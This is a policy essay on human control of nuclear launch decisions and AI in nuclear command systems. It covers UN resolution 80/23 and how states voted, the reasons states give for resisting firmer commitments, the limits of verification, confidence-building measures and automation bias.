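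On 1 December the full General Assembly passed it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The Central African Republic had joined the opponents. The other 22 of the UN's 193 members did not take part.

The nuclear-armed states divided as follows, by the count of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore:

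| State | Vote on resolution 80/23 | Widest promise of its own |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Informing, deciding and executing |
| Britain | Against | Informing, deciding and executing |
| France | Against | Informing, deciding and executing |
| Russia | Against | None known |
| Israel | Against | None known |
| North Korea | Against | None known |
| China | Abstained | The decision |
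| India | Abstained | The decision |
| Pakistan | Abstained | None known |

Britain, France and the United States, which have made the widest promises, all voted against a resolution whose preamble takes note of some of those promises. They complained that its drafters had ignored the benefits of AI for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and did not object to human control itself. Their votes are good evidence that they refuse to let other states define the commitment for them, but not that they want machines to launch missiles.

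The resolution received 118 votes in favour, none of them from a state with nuclear weapons. RSIS argues that it has already created some expectations about responsible conduct, and that four of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT opposed it to guard against such expectations. This is plausible, since a government that thought the resolution meaningless could easily have abstained. But these expectations are not yet obligations. In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered a long series of General Assembly resolutions that condemned the use of nuclear weapons. It found that they showed deep concern but did not establish a legal ban, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. The same reasoning would apply even more strongly to a single resolution that no nuclear-armed state supported.

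The Assembly also passed a broader resolution on military AI that day, by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea were the only nuclear-armed states to oppose it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. It reversed its position within a year, after a change of president.

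### The diplomatic record in 2026

Diplomats had several chances in 2026 to build on resolution 80/23, but so far little has come of them. The NPT's five-yearly review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, 2026), so its members did not agree to anything its drafts may have contained about AI. In June, UN members and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days of informal talks on military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. The broader 2025 resolution had called for these talks as a place to exchange views.

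Resolution 80/23 also put nuclear command and AI on the agenda of the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026, where India made its statement. It is unclear whether states also voted on a successor resolution. News reports cover other disarmament votes at the session, such as the 150 to 7 vote for Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, but there is no sign of a vote on this subject.

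Russia did win a vote on AI that autumn, in the Assembly's economic committee. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that 79 states supported Russia's resolution on sharing the technology, 57 opposed it and 42 abstained. North Korea, which like Russia is one of the four silent nuclear-armed states, co-sponsored it. The drafters expressly excluded military uses, so the resolution takes no position on nuclear launches.

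The present American administration has opposed international rules on AI. In 2025 its delegation told the First Committee that a UN attempt to settle AI's future would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty", Bjertén and Varella report. At the Security Council in September 2026, an American representative again rejected global governance of AI, while China's called for limits and closer cooperation. Two months later, at a conference on conventional weapons, about 100 countries supported regulating weapons with little or no human oversight. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the delegates settled for up to two more years of talks, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

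None of these positions withdraws the American promise about nuclear weapons. A government can reject UN rules on AI and still insist that only its president may order a launch. But every American promise in the table dates from before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration's objections to UN rules do not renew them. Washington would give up very little by reaffirming the promise publicly, and doing so would show Beijing that the joint statement was a commitment by the United States and not only by Biden.

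### Whether the promises amount to a norm

A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct that states invoke, follow and hold others to. Human control of the launch decision is probably becoming one. Human control of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as a whole is not yet a norm among nuclear-armed states, because only three of them profess anything close to it.

The evidence is strongest on what states say publicly. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control, including two pairs of rivals (China and the United States, and China and India). China and India refer only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, so any expectation the five share can cover only that decision. No nuclear-armed government seems to have openly claimed a right to let a machine decide. Russia made a procedural argument at the UN, saying that the nuclear-armed states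 should discuss the matter among themselves first.

The four silent states are still a serious gap. Russia has one of the two largest arsenals, and it inherited Perimeter. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, likewise lists uneven commitments among the main limits of the UN's approach, along with rivalry and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. Declarations by Russia and Pakistan would strengthen the norm more than another hundred votes from countries without nuclear weapons.

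It is harder to tell whether states follow the rule because of their promises. As far as outsiders know, a person makes the launch decision in every nuclear-armed state, though there is some doubt about Russia. But most of these states would probably do the same without a promise. Keeping a promise is good evidence of a norm only when a state gives something up to keep it, for instance by cancelling an automated system that its generals wanted, and there is no known case of this.

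The October 2024 framework is the best available substitute, because a government that did not mean its promise would have had little reason to bind its own agencies to it without allowing waivers. But Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union criticised the framework as a whole for lacking transparency and independent oversight. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell whether the agencies obey it. RSIS adds that states have yet to settle what counts as human control or oversight in practice, and it is hard to follow a rule consistently while its main terms are undefined.

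There is almost no evidence on whether states would object to a breach, since no state is known to have broken one of these promises. The nearest precedent is the Soviet Perimeter system, which is decades older than the promises. The United States reportedly responded to it by signaling that it would not target the Soviet leadership, which was a sensible way to reduce the danger but not a protest that the Soviet Union had broken a rule. In 2024, Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, said that all countries should sign up to the American policy of keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions, but asking governments to make a promise is easier than making them keep it.

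If a state announced an automated launch system, or a rival discovered one, the reaction would show more clearly whether nuclear-armed states regard human control as a rule for everyone. Protests from other nuclear-armed states would suggest that they do. So would a denial by the accused government, or its insistence that a person was still in charge, because either response would imply that an automated system would give others grounds to complain. But a state might break its promise without anyone finding out, because launch software would be easier to hide than Perimeter's command rockets were.

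## Why states resist firmer commitments

A government that intends to keep people in charge of a nuclear launch may still refuse to bind itself because it dislikes the wording, distrusts the other parties or wants something in return. Some of these reasons are on record, because diplomats could explain their votes on resolution 80/23, in which the UN General Assembly demanded human control of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists explanations from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. Governments rarely announce their less flattering motives, so outsiders have to infer them from other statements and behaviour.

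### Secrecy

Russia's delegate told the First Committee that AI in nuclear command touches on "extremely sensitive issues", and that discussion of it belongs mainly among states with nuclear weapons (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025, in the interpreters' English). He may have been thinking of details an enemy could exploit, such as who takes over when the leader dies, which would reveal whom to kill next, or the format of an attack report, which would show what to forge. In June 1980 a corrupted test message in that format was enough to cause a false alarm.

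China takes a similar view of nuclear openness in general. On the same day, while explaining a vote against a Japanese resolution on disarmament, its delegate objected to turning transparency measures into uniform standards. He argued that each state should disclose what suits its own conditions, because states differ in the size of their forces, their policies and their surroundings. Another reason, which he did not give, is probably that a state with a smaller arsenal has more to lose from each disclosure. An enemy that learns how to disable 50 missiles threatens a much larger share of a small force than of a large one.

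Secrecy is a poor reason to refuse a promise of human control, though it is a good reason to keep foreign inspectors out of a command post. The UN General Assembly asked states to publish their policies and left any further disclosure voluntary, "without prejudice to national security". A state could have complied with a single sentence. Britain, France and the United States had already published such a sentence without revealing anything an enemy could use.

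### Leaving rivals unsure

No government told the committee that it wants its rivals to wonder whether a machine would retaliate for a dead leader. This motive is an inference from the logic of deterrence. Take a state whose leaders have a 40% chance of surviving a first strike and ordering retaliation. It has no automated launch system, but its enemy thinks there is a one in five chance that it does, and that such a system would work 90% of the time. The enemy then expects retaliation with probability

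0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.508

The enemy's doubt alone has raised the figure from 40% to about 51%. The state has also avoided the main danger of automation, a malfunction, because it hasn't built the machine. If the enemy believed a promise of human control, the extra deterrence would disappear.

North Korea is the clearest example of a state that benefits from uncertainty about how its nuclear weapons would be launched. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over the weapons, but also provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether officers or a machine would carry out that strike. Officers with standing orders seem more likely, but anyone planning to kill Kim would have to consider both. Russia may benefit in a similar way from uncertainty about Perimeter, the Soviet-era retaliation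 system. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so publishing a policy on who may launch them would be awkward.

For other states the motive is much weaker. If the leaders' chance of retaliating is already 98%, the same doubt adds less than half a percentage point to that chance. Britain also shows that a state can promise human control over the use of its nuclear weapons while staying deliberately ambiguous about when, how and on what scale it would use them.

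Deliberate ambiguity also carries risks. A rival that suspects a state has an automated launch system may build its own, or may fear a mistaken launch and plan to destroy the system early. In an assurance game, where each side restrains itself only if it expects the other to do the same, ambiguity makes restraint less likely on both sides.

### Wording that might catch too much

In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, gave one reason for opposing resolution 80/23, that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments also repeated their promise of human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. By joining the statement, the Trump administration reaffirmed the American promise nine months after taking office.

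The complaint about benefits has some basis. The drafters mentioned opportunities only for AI that would help with disarmament, for example by making it easier to verify. They left out earlier and more accurate warning of attack, which is probably the benefit that most interests the people who run nuclear forces.

A more practical worry may lie behind the complaint, although none of the three governments stated it. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 as a whole, whether or not a system uses AI. In the American system, computers process the satellites' heat readings before any officer sees them, and discard some that nobody will ever look at. Many would say people control such a program because they wrote it and can switch it off. A stricter reader could disagree and accuse the United States of a breach over equipment it has run for decades. The three governments' own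 formula protects them from this accusation because it covers only actions they consider critical.

India abstained for related reasons. Its delegate said in November 2025 that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI in NC3 needed more deliberation because states lacked a common understanding of the concepts. He added that AI might improve NC3 and that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Russia's delegate went further, saying that without agreed definitions of artificial intelligence and human control, any commitment would be speculative and open to varied interpretations.

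States without nuclear weapons made some of the same criticisms, so the criticisms are more than a pretext. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia voted in favour but also wanted more on the opportunities. Switzerland also voted in favour, but complained that the text did not address what human control requires in the nuclear field. It abstained on a paragraph about the technical faults of AI because the paragraph mixed dangers common to all digital systems, such as intrusion, with those particular to AI. In the committee, 94 states voted for that paragraph and 115 for the resolution.

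The argument about definitions is nonetheless weaker than it looks. The American and Chinese presidents did not have to settle what counts as AI before endorsing human control of the launch decision, because such a rule covers any machine. "Human control" does need a definition, at least for hard cases, but a government can rule out the obvious case of a computer that launches by itself without resolving the hard ones. Russia could have proposed a text limited to that obvious case, but in its explanation it only urged others to vote no.

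### A step toward wider limits

A government may also accept the nuclear rule but fear the precedent it would set. Russia's delegate said the drafters were "prejudging the outcomes" of difficult international talks on the military use of AI. He thought it counterproductive to separate the nuclear question from strategic stability as a whole. If states first settle what human control means for nuclear weapons, negotiators working on drones or missile defence will probably quote that definition.

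The United States voted against both the nuclear resolution and the companion resolution on military AI in general, but the reason it gave for opposing the nuclear one was milder. Bjertén and Varella report that, on the general resolution, the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology and American forces under centralised control. It made no such charge against the nuclear resolution. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) on the nuclear texts does not mention AI and refers readers to the joint statement with Britain and France. Although the stated reasons differed, Klare treats both votes as products of one outlook. That is a reasonable inference, especially as the administration has committed itself to leading the world in AI and bringing it into the armed forces.

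Some governments understandably fear that the nuclear rule would lead to limits on other weapons, because many of its advocates hope it will. Earlier arms agreements tended to lead to limits only on similar weapons, if they led to any. If that pattern holds, both groups overestimate how far the limits would spread. Diplomats could also address the fear directly by adding a clause that the agreement sets no precedent for other weapons. Such a clause would disappoint some advocates, but it would not weaken the nuclear rule.

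### Disarmament language and the right to ask

Resolution 80/23 opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them, and it repeats the phrase "pending the total elimination" four times. Mexico's delegate introduced the text as an interim measure until complete disarmament, and Zimbabwe's delegate stressed that a vote for human control did not permit the use of nuclear weapons. For these states, the wording prevents a safety rule from making nuclear arsenals look acceptable. But a government that intends to keep its arsenal may see the same wording as an admission that the arsenal is temporary.

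France, Britain and the United States did not give this as a reason for rejecting resolution 80/23. But in the same statement they opposed several other texts because of their disarmament language. They objected in particular to mentions of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. They also denied that the treaty contributes in any way to customary international law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. Given this caution, they are likely to watch the wording of other texts closely too.

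Pakistan and North Korea objected to being lectured, though they were again speaking about other resolutions. Pakistan's delegate said that the debate on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons sidestepped the "legitimate security concerns" of states that rely on them. North Korea's delegate said that no resolution in the committee should question its right to have them. Neither position implies that the country wants machines to control nuclear weapons. Pakistan has warned the UN that combining AI with nuclear forces and plans for their use can lead to miscalculation, accidents and catastrophe.

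Russia's view that nuclear-armed states should talk among themselves first has some merit, because only they know how their systems work and they would have to carry out any agreement. But the other 184 UN members could suffer from a nuclear war they had no part in starting, which gives them a strong claim to be heard. Some of them also feel that compromise has achieved nothing. Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which "still elected to turn their back".

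States often accept a principle only in their own words. At the military AI summit in A Coruña in February 2026, the Chinese diplomat Li Chijiang set out his government's concept of "human-centered" military AI, but China did not endorse the closing document, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could test how much the authorship and the disarmament language matter by writing their own text. They have done so on other subjects, as in January 2022, when their leaders jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They do not appear to have issued a joint statement on AI. Since Russia says that these talks should start among the nuclear-armed states, the United States or China could propose one and see whether Russia agrees.

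### Arms talks as leverage

Governments sometimes withhold cooperation on arms control to put pressure on a rival over another issue. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty on warheads, citing American support for Ukraine. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. A government could withhold a promise of human control for the same purpose. If a rival wants the promise and the government would give up nothing by making it, the government has a reason to hold out for something in return.

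Speeches in the First Committee in late 2025 show how easily other disputes enter the debate. American diplomats said that the obstacle to disarmament was not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" but the failure of China and Russia to engage in serious talks. A few days earlier, China's delegate had criticised a different text on similar grounds. He said that the states with the largest arsenals must reduce them first, and objected to a phrase that counted China among the top three because he thought it would help "a certain nuclear superpower" avoid its own responsibilities.

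No government has said that it is withholding a promise of human control as a bargaining chip, and China's conduct in 2024 is evidence that it was not doing so. Xi endorsed human control together with Biden four months after China broke off the arms control talks. Perhaps the promise was too small to trade for concessions on Taiwan, or perhaps both men wanted a success to announce at their last meeting. The desire for leverage better explains why a state would refuse to hold regular technical talks than why it would refuse to agree to a one-sentence statement.

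### What an inspector could see

Governments that take commitments seriously often ask for verification before they accept one. India abstained on a call for more states to join those that have voluntarily stopped producing material for nuclear weapons, because such a step is "voluntary, reversible, and not verifiable". It said it would prefer a treaty with checks. Israel told the committee that the verification system of the nuclear test-ban treaty has to be complete before the treaty can enter into force. Every existing promise of human control over nuclear weapons is also voluntary, reversible and not verifiable, at least as a commitment to other states.

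Limits on missiles are fairly easy to verify, but a rule about who makes the launch decision gives inspectors much less to look at. A missile silo takes a long time to build, and satellites can photograph the work. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could also visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year and count the warheads on selected missiles.

Inspectors who examined the hardware in a rival's command post could learn what the system is able to do, but not whether its owners allow it to act without human approval. They might find computers, cables and a screen on which an officer approves or rejects a proposed order. The same computers could run a program that waits for the officer's decision or one that sends the order if the officer doesn't respond within ten seconds, and the difference might be a single setting.

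Inspectors could ask to read the program, but it might have millions of lines, and any part that had learned from examples would consist largely of numbers that even its builders could not fully interpret. The inspectors would also need to know that the program they were shown was the one in use. Engineers normally check this by comparing cryptographic hashes, short strings computed from the files that will differ if the files differ by even one character. But if the host's own computer calculates the hash, a dishonest host can make it display the expected answer. The inspectors would have to connect their own equipment, and no military is likely to allow a rival's device near its launch network.

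Physical barriers would be easier to check. If a missile can fire only when people turn keys that close an electrical circuit, an inspector can examine the keys and trace the wires. Ruling out a second way to launch the missile is harder, because the inspector would have to search the whole system. Perimeter's command rockets, for example, were designed to launch missiles without any action by the missiles' own crews, so an inspector who watched those crews practise would not have learned that this route existed.

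Opening the software to a rival would also make it less safe. The rival could learn which heat readings the system dismisses as sunlight, and try to make a launch look like sunlight. It could learn how many sensors must agree, and so how many to blind. It might also find errors that the owners had missed. An intruder could use the same knowledge to create a false alarm, which is one of the dangers human control is supposed to reduce. Two governments that were both keeping their word could therefore both refuse to open their code, and neither should treat the other's refusal as evidence of cheating.

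Even perfect inspectors would have trouble with the speed of a change. Suppose they could recognise a forbidden setting at a glance, and that they made 18 surprise visits a year on random days. If a government switched to automatic launch for *d* days in the year, the chance of catching it would be

1 − (1 − *d*/365)^18

The chance of detection is about 29% for a week-long crisis and about 5% for a single day. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a 5% chance of detection deters cheating only if the penalty is more than 20, or about seven times the value of mutual restraint. The real chance would be lower, because New START gave the host more than a day's notice of a visit, ample time to change a setting back, and because governments are least likely to welcome a rival's inspectors during a crisis.

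The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) predicted that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements". It may well do so for agreements on missiles, because software can search satellite images for new silos faster than people can. But satellite images cannot show whether a launch system inside a bunker is set to require human approval.

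The two largest nuclear powers are not eager to develop new verification methods together either. In 2025 Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, which would first meet in 2027. Russia and the United States cast the only two votes against it in the committee, while France and India voted for it. The United States objected to the cost. Russia objected to building universal verification tools before anyone knew which treaty they were for, and said it would disregard work done without its experts. Russia's objection to universal tools has some force here, since methods for counting warheads would be of little use for checking launch software.

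### Two promises without verification

Governments have made such promises before. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that by the end of May their countries would no longer aim strategic missiles at each other. The United States set its land-based missiles to fall in the open ocean if they launched by accident. The agreement had no verification, because a target is only data in a guidance computer. Crews could restore the old targets within minutes, or within seconds according to Bruce Blair, a critic of prompt launch. Although he had no way of knowing whether it was true, Clinton told Congress in 1995 that no Russian missile was pointed at America's children.

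The 1994 agreement still had some value, because an American missile launched by accident on an ordinary day would probably have landed in the sea, whether or not Russia had complied. Blair argued that a Russian missile in the same situation would have reverted to its wartime target, so the benefit may have been one-sided. In January 2022 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states repeated that none of their weapons were targeted at one another or at any other state. Within two months Russia had invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on a special alert, and outsiders could not tell whether the targets had changed.

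A promise of human control is more vulnerable to a crisis than a promise of detargeting. Detargeting protects against accidents in peacetime, so it provides most of its benefit even if both sides expect to abandon it in war. Human control matters most when warnings of an attack are arriving and leaders are frightened. If a government abandons it then, having kept the promise for years will have achieved very little.

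The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more discouraging precedent. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but doesn't provide for inspections. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, so it had little left to give up. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, signed it and secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Other countries learned of the programme mainly from this accident and from defecting scientists. Some Soviet veterans later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections they had no good way to find out.

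Biological weapons and launch software are hard to verify for similar reasons. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector has to judge what the equipment is for. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets of biological defence and private industry. A government could raise both objections to inspections of a nuclear command post, and they would be stronger there.

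| Promise | What inspectors would have to check | Time needed to reverse it | Agreed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, 2011–2026 | Missiles, launchers and warheads | Weeks to years | Up to 18 visits a year, until they stopped in 2020 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The purpose of laboratory work | Weeks to months | None, though members exchange information |
| Detargeting, 1994 | Data in guidance computers | Seconds to minutes | None |
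| Human control of launch | Software settings and officers' orders | Possibly seconds | None |

A state could secretly break a commitment to human control more easily than the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme, because it would need far fewer people and so have fewer potential defectors. It would usually also gain less, because an automated launch system deters only enemies who know or suspect it exists, whereas a secret stock of anthrax can still be used as a weapon. A government that wanted the system for deterrence would have to reveal it or at least hint at it, and other states would then know that it had broken its promise. The exception is a government that wants a secret system to calm its own leaders, as Perimeter's designers said they did.

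The Biological Weapons Convention still had some success. Nearly every state has joined it, and no government now claims a right to biological weapons. Unverified promises can evidently make a practice shameful, even though they cannot stop a determined state that expects to avoid detection.

### What governments can do without inspectors

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make a state's intentions easier to judge. The Assembly called for them in resolution 80/23, but states that rejected the resolution could still adopt them. They would be most useful for governments that are content to keep human control as long as their rivals do, because these governments need only reasonable confidence that their rivals are keeping it.

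The easiest step is to publish a fuller doctrine. A government could state whether a person must approve a launch after the warning arrives. Requiring this would rule out a machine acting on a choice the leader made months earlier. The government could also state whether the rule applies in wartime and after the leader's death. Rivals would learn what the government tells its officers to do, though not whether the software matched the doctrine. They could quote the doctrine if the government violated it, and they would notice if a later edition left the promise out. Some governments would refuse to discuss what happens after the leader's death, for fear of helping an enemy who plans to kill him, but they could still publish the rest.

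Domestic law goes further, because it lets people inside a country check what foreigners cannot. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, congressional auditors and two senators investigated the American warning system and published much of what they found. Congress could require cleared auditors to examine launch software and announce only whether it complied with the law. A rival would learn that somebody outside the military had looked, and that a president would need other people's cooperation to change the rule. But it would not see the classified findings and might not believe the announcement. Such a law would also offer very little reassurance in a country where neither the legislature nor the courts restrain the leader. Washington could therefore reassure Moscow and Beijing through such laws better than they could reassure Washington. That is unfair, but an American law would require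 little of the United States and would still reduce its rivals' fears.

Shared definitions would answer the complaint that Russia and India made. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have done similar work before, publishing a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015 that China coordinated. Experts could now decide which hypothetical cases count as human control, such as a program that discards possible warnings before any person sees them, or an officer with 30 seconds to stop an order that will otherwise go out. The answers would show how each government understands its own promise without describing its actual system, although refusing to discuss a case might reveal something. They would not show what any government does in practice. But once the terms were settled, states could no longer cite a lack of agreed definitions as a reason not to make a promise.

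Exchanges on safety procedures have an encouraging precedent. In late 1999, officials worried that older computers would misread the year 2000 and that warning systems might fail or give false alarms. For several weeks, including New Year's Eve, Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado Springs and watched American data on missile launches. Neither side had to show the other its code. The arrangement worked because each had an obvious interest in preventing the other from making a mistake.

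Officials could meet in the same way to discuss AI. They could compare how they test software before it goes into a warning centre, what they train crews to do when a program and a radar give conflicting readings, and how one country would tell another that its system had malfunctioned. They could also describe old failures they had already fixed. Each side would get a sense of how seriously the other takes false alarms and would know whom to telephone during one, but it would not learn about the other's current weaknesses or whether it had a hidden automatic mode. Either side could also easily cancel such meetings in a quarrel, as China did in 2024. Minor disputes can stop cooperation too. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but their governments disagreed over taxes and legal liability, and it never opened.

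## Whether control of the final decision is enough

Machines could still influence the launch decision even if every nuclear-armed state promised that a person would make it and kept that promise. They could determine which signals count as a warning, which responses the leader sees and how many minutes remain to choose one. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They count seven nuclear-armed states, by including Russia and Pakistan, that have said in some form that people will stay in control, but add that the models may still shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers.

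A president might learn at 3 a.m. that software has detected 40 missiles, rates the warning as 97% reliable and recommends one of three strikes. He has a real choice if an officer has checked the radar separately, an adviser disagrees with the software and the options include waiting. If everyone on the call is reading the same output and the only options are strikes, he still makes the decision but has very little basis for refusing.

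Supporters of AI in nuclear forces expect it to increase leaders' control by giving them better information and more time. Critics expect leaders to approve conclusions they cannot check. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams sides with the critics, writing that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has left them too little time to do otherwise.

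### What is known about AI in nuclear forces

The most direct public evidence comes from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the American nuclear forces. Daryl Kimball quoted two of its commanders in remarks for the Arms Control Association. In October 2024, the then commander said advanced AI and data analysis provide "decision advantage", and saw potential for integrating conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. In March 2026, the current commander said AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret vast streams of data.

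These statements confirm that the command uses AI, but they do not specify for which tasks. Its work includes intelligence, logistics and a great deal of administration, as well as warning and strike planning. The present commander was also describing his response to a Pentagon initiative to build an "AI-first" workforce, which gave him a reason to make AI sound important. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged, also in 2026, that AI in nuclear operations was a low priority at the Pentagon, and they could still be right if STRATCOM uses it mainly to sort data.

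Much more is public about conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System extensively in the war against Iran. Maven combines image recognition with other data to identify targets, and it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Earlier, about 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

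Nuclear planners do similar work, so they will probably want similar tools. Williams writes that AI is already supporting intelligence analysis, targeting and decisions across the "nuclear enterprise". She may well be right, but no government has confirmed all of this.

| Use of AI | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting large streams of data at STRATCOM | Its commander's statement in March 2026 | Confirmed, without details |
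| Finding targets in conventional war | Reports on Maven in the Iran war | Widely reported, but not nuclear |
| Judging whether an object is a missile | Northrop Grumman's software for the US Space Force | In development in 2024 |
| Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data | A Pentagon plan | Planned |
| Drafting or ranking nuclear strike options | Similar work in conventional planning | Inference |
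| Making the launch decision | None | No known case, with some doubt about Russia's Perimeter |

Even less information is available about the other nuclear-armed states. Kahn and colleagues write that China and Russia, like the United States, are experimenting with AI in their command structures to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it, but this claim is about conventional combat.

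### What AI could improve

Supporters' best examples are tasks whose results people can check. A program can compare the speed and path of thousands of objects with those of known missiles without getting tired. It could also test every alert against known causes of error, such as the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that caused the Soviet system's false alarm in 1983. If this removed nine out of ten false alarms before they reached a senior officer, the officer would have more time for each remaining alert.

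Network security is a similar case. An intruder who wants to forge a warning usually has to do something unusual first, such as logging in at an odd hour or copying a file nobody normally opens. Software that has learned what normal traffic looks like can search some 250 connected systems for such signs much faster than a human team. The need is growing because attackers have AI too. Williams mentions a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic with evidence that governments and other groups had tried to use advanced AI for cyber operations.

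AI could also save time, though less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Software can shorten the human work involved in responding to an attack, but it cannot slow a missile or bring it within radar range sooner. Suppose a 30-minute attack leaves roughly 13 minutes for the call to the president, the briefing and his decision, and the call and briefing take four of them. If software prepared the briefing during the call and cut those four minutes to one, the president would have about 12 minutes to think instead of nine.

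AI might also give a president better options than the prepared plans in his briefcase. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, expect language models to help officials summarise documents, predict an adversary's moves and draft courses of action, and to run many more war games than people could. A president who sees a limited response that fits the situation may be less likely to order a large, ill-suited one.

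### What AI could make worse

Automating steps to save time can remove people whose doubts were useful. Kimball quotes a 2021 prediction by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that AI would automate some intermediate stages between the sensor and the weapon. The commission was discussing how forces find and hit targets, and it saw this automation as an advantage. In nuclear warning, however, officers at intermediate stages stopped the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and Stanislav Petrov held such a post in 1983. If software did their work, a false warning could reach the president sooner and with fewer signs that anything was wrong.

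Software that speeds up assessments may not give the president more time to decide. Once staff can produce an assessment in one minute, commanders may convene the launch conference earlier and expect an answer earlier. They may also be tempted to trust a confident reading of the satellite data without waiting for the radar, which would save several minutes but remove a separate check that has caught false alarms before.

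AI can weaken the check of comparing satellite and radar data, even if everyone waits for both. If one program interprets both sets of data, a flaw in it can make both appear to show the same nonexistent attack. A language model that summarises the warning, reviews the intelligence and drafts the options could repeat one mistake three times, and the president might mistake the repetition for independent agreement. Buying the programs from different companies would only partly help, because they may have been trained on much of the same data.

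The critics' third worry is that AI could encourage a first strike. A leader who thinks he can destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike may be tempted to try it in a crisis, and the main obstacle has been that some weapons are hard to find. As an invented example, suppose an enemy has 20 mobile missile launchers and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If software that tracks vehicles in satellite images raises the 90% to 99%, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to about 82%.

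The attacker's confidence would depend on software that nobody had tested against this enemy in a real war. If the true figure were still 90%, he should expect two launchers to survive, and each might carry several warheads. Decoys could make the result worse, since one trick might fool the software about many launchers at once.

An enemy that believes the tracking works might plan to launch earlier, give more officers the power to launch, or automate its retaliation, even if the tracking does not work. A promise of human control does not address the attacker's side of this problem, because a person would still order the strike.

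The mechanisms in all three arguments are plausible, but nobody has publicly shown that any of them has operated in a nuclear force. The worry about shared errors is the best supported because it has a precedent from 1979, when corrupted data reached four command posts.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

A person who controls the final decision is a useful safeguard only if they sometimes reject the machine's advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes rejection less likely. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

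Trusting an automated system too much and trusting it too little may both have cost lives. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air defences killed three people. The system's automatic tracking and identification failed, and the military's usual practice was to rely on the automated settings. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept this.

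A little algebra shows how the two errors combine. Let *w* be the chance that the machine is wrong about an ambiguous signal, *b* the chance that a person then goes along with it, and *r* the chance that the person overrules the machine when it is right. The final judgement is wrong with probability

*wb* + (1 − *w*)*r*

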